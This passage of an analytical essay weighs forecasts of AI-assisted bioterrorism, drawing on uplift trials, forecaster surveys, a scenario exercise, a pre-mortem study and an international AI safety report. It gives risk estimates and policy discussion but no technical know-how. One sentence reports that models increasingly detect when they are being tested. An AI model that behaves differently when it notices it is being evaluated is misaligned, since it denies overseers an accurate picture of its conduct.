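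I doubt that this follows. Someone who expected the ability in the 2030s may have pictured it in a model that was also much better at everything else. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with the leading models of summer 2025 were no more likely to complete the full sequence of tasks than novices without them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That is a smaller increase than the fivefold one earlier forecasters expected if AI scored highly on a test. The later forecasters may already have included some help from AI in their baseline, but their estimate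 seems more useful because it depends on what people can do in a laboratory.

Politicians and scholars who predicted terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction in the 2000s mostly overestimated terrorists' abilities, whereas the biosecurity and virology experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. A good forecast of AI-assisted terrorism has to judge both terrorists' abilities and AI progress correctly, and people who know a lot about one may know little about the other. Superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did.

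Even ten years without such an epidemic wouldn't show which estimate is correct, because that is the most likely outcome whether the annual risk is 0.3 or 1.5 per cent.

### Lone attackers, groups and states

"Human-caused" could refer to a terrorist, a state's weapons programme or a careless laboratory, though the precautions would affect them very differently. A law requiring companies to check orders for genetic material might stop a lone attacker but not a government that can make its own.

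*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a science degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, with 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The abstract of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, another version of the same report, gives an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 expected deaths.

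Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the first version and about 2 million in the second. Most years would have no deaths. The two versions differ by less than a factor of two, which is little for such a rare event, but both come from the same simple model of past cases and expert judgement, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

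If these figures are compared with the specialists' baseline of 0.3 per cent for all human causes, lone attackers would account for a third to a half of the present risk. Groups, states and accidents would account for the rest, so the total would overstate the risk from terrorists. The comparison is rough because the studies surveyed different people and used different questions.

An earlier contest did have separate questions about states and other attackers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters, to estimate the chances of various global disasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* adds together the predictions for the two kinds of attacker, so its totals don't show which worried people more. Both superforecasters and experts thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe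 or human extinction. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are mainly of historical interest.

Some specialists remain much less worried about novices. In September 2026 researchers at Imperial College London said that the next pandemic was more likely to come from an existing virus, such as bird flu, than from one designed by AI. Pickover, in *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*, quotes the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who said it still takes "quite technologically sophisticated actors" to engineer a harmful pathogen with AI, but expected the barriers to fall. His colleague Wendy Barclay pointed out that making vaccines and drugs requires the same knowledge as making weapons. Ferguson's view is compatible with a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent, because a few capable people would be enough to create that risk.

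In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. Those who do rarely have the biological skill or the resources. Dario Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing skill. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how many people have the motive and lack only the skill, which a survey of biologists can't measure.

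### Imagining an attack in detail

Scenario exercises ask people to work through a possible attack instead of estimating its probability. Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea. Cum transformă inteligența artificială viitorul războaielor*, a Romanian account based on reporting by The Telegraph, describes one that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, presented at the Munich Security Conference. In it, a fictional dissident group uses AI to help make a dangerous virus, which spreads to 13 countries within weeks. By the time a vaccine arrives a little over a year later, more than 850 million people have caught the disease and 60 million have died. The researchers involved called the scenario realistic and highly plausible.

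The attackers in the story are trained microbiologists and virologists who work behind a registered company with all the necessary permits. They resemble the Aum scientists or a small state laboratory much more than a novice with a chatbot, so the exercise fits the suspicion that AI helps experts most. It also exposes a weakness in one of the precautions the forecasters trusted, because a supplier that checks only whether a customer is a legitimate company would have accepted this group's order.

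The organisers chose the figure of 60 million deaths, so it is not evidence of how deadly an attack would be. Detail can also mislead, because each added step makes a story more vivid but less likely to happen as described. The exercise shows that informed people could find no obvious reason why the attack was impossible, and it helps identify the points at which someone could have stopped the group.

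The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, is more systematic. A pre-mortem starts from an imagined failure and works backwards to its likely causes. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors use current evidence to examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major terrorist attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. They describe two hypothetical attacks and end with nine predictions about how the first real one may happen. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, so the paper draws on rare first-hand knowledge of how such a group uses AI.

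Researchers who start by looking for institutions' mistakes will probably find some, and may give less attention to the attackers' own skill. But the emphasis matters when judging who is decisive. If terrorists succeed only because a developer ignored a warning or a government failed to act on one, institutions share responsibility for the outcome even though they didn't want it. Unlike the story told in Munich, the predictions can also be proved wrong. But they concern how an attack would happen, so ten years without an attack would leave them untested.

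### What governments may do first

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to say what scientists agree on, and was guided by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The report treats crime with AI as well documented but says systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. For biological weapons, it notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models did help.

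Overall, the report concludes that AI is improving faster than evidence about its risks can accumulate. Governments may commit to measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested. The report's account of what AI can do is already out of date, because it appeared in February 2026, two months before Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network.

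Many people in national security seem ready for governments to give safety more weight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The sample was small, at just over 100 people, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. An AI-caused catastrophe also need not involve a hostile actor.

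The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model and new powers under the EU's AI Act, neither of which depends on a terrorist attack happening first.
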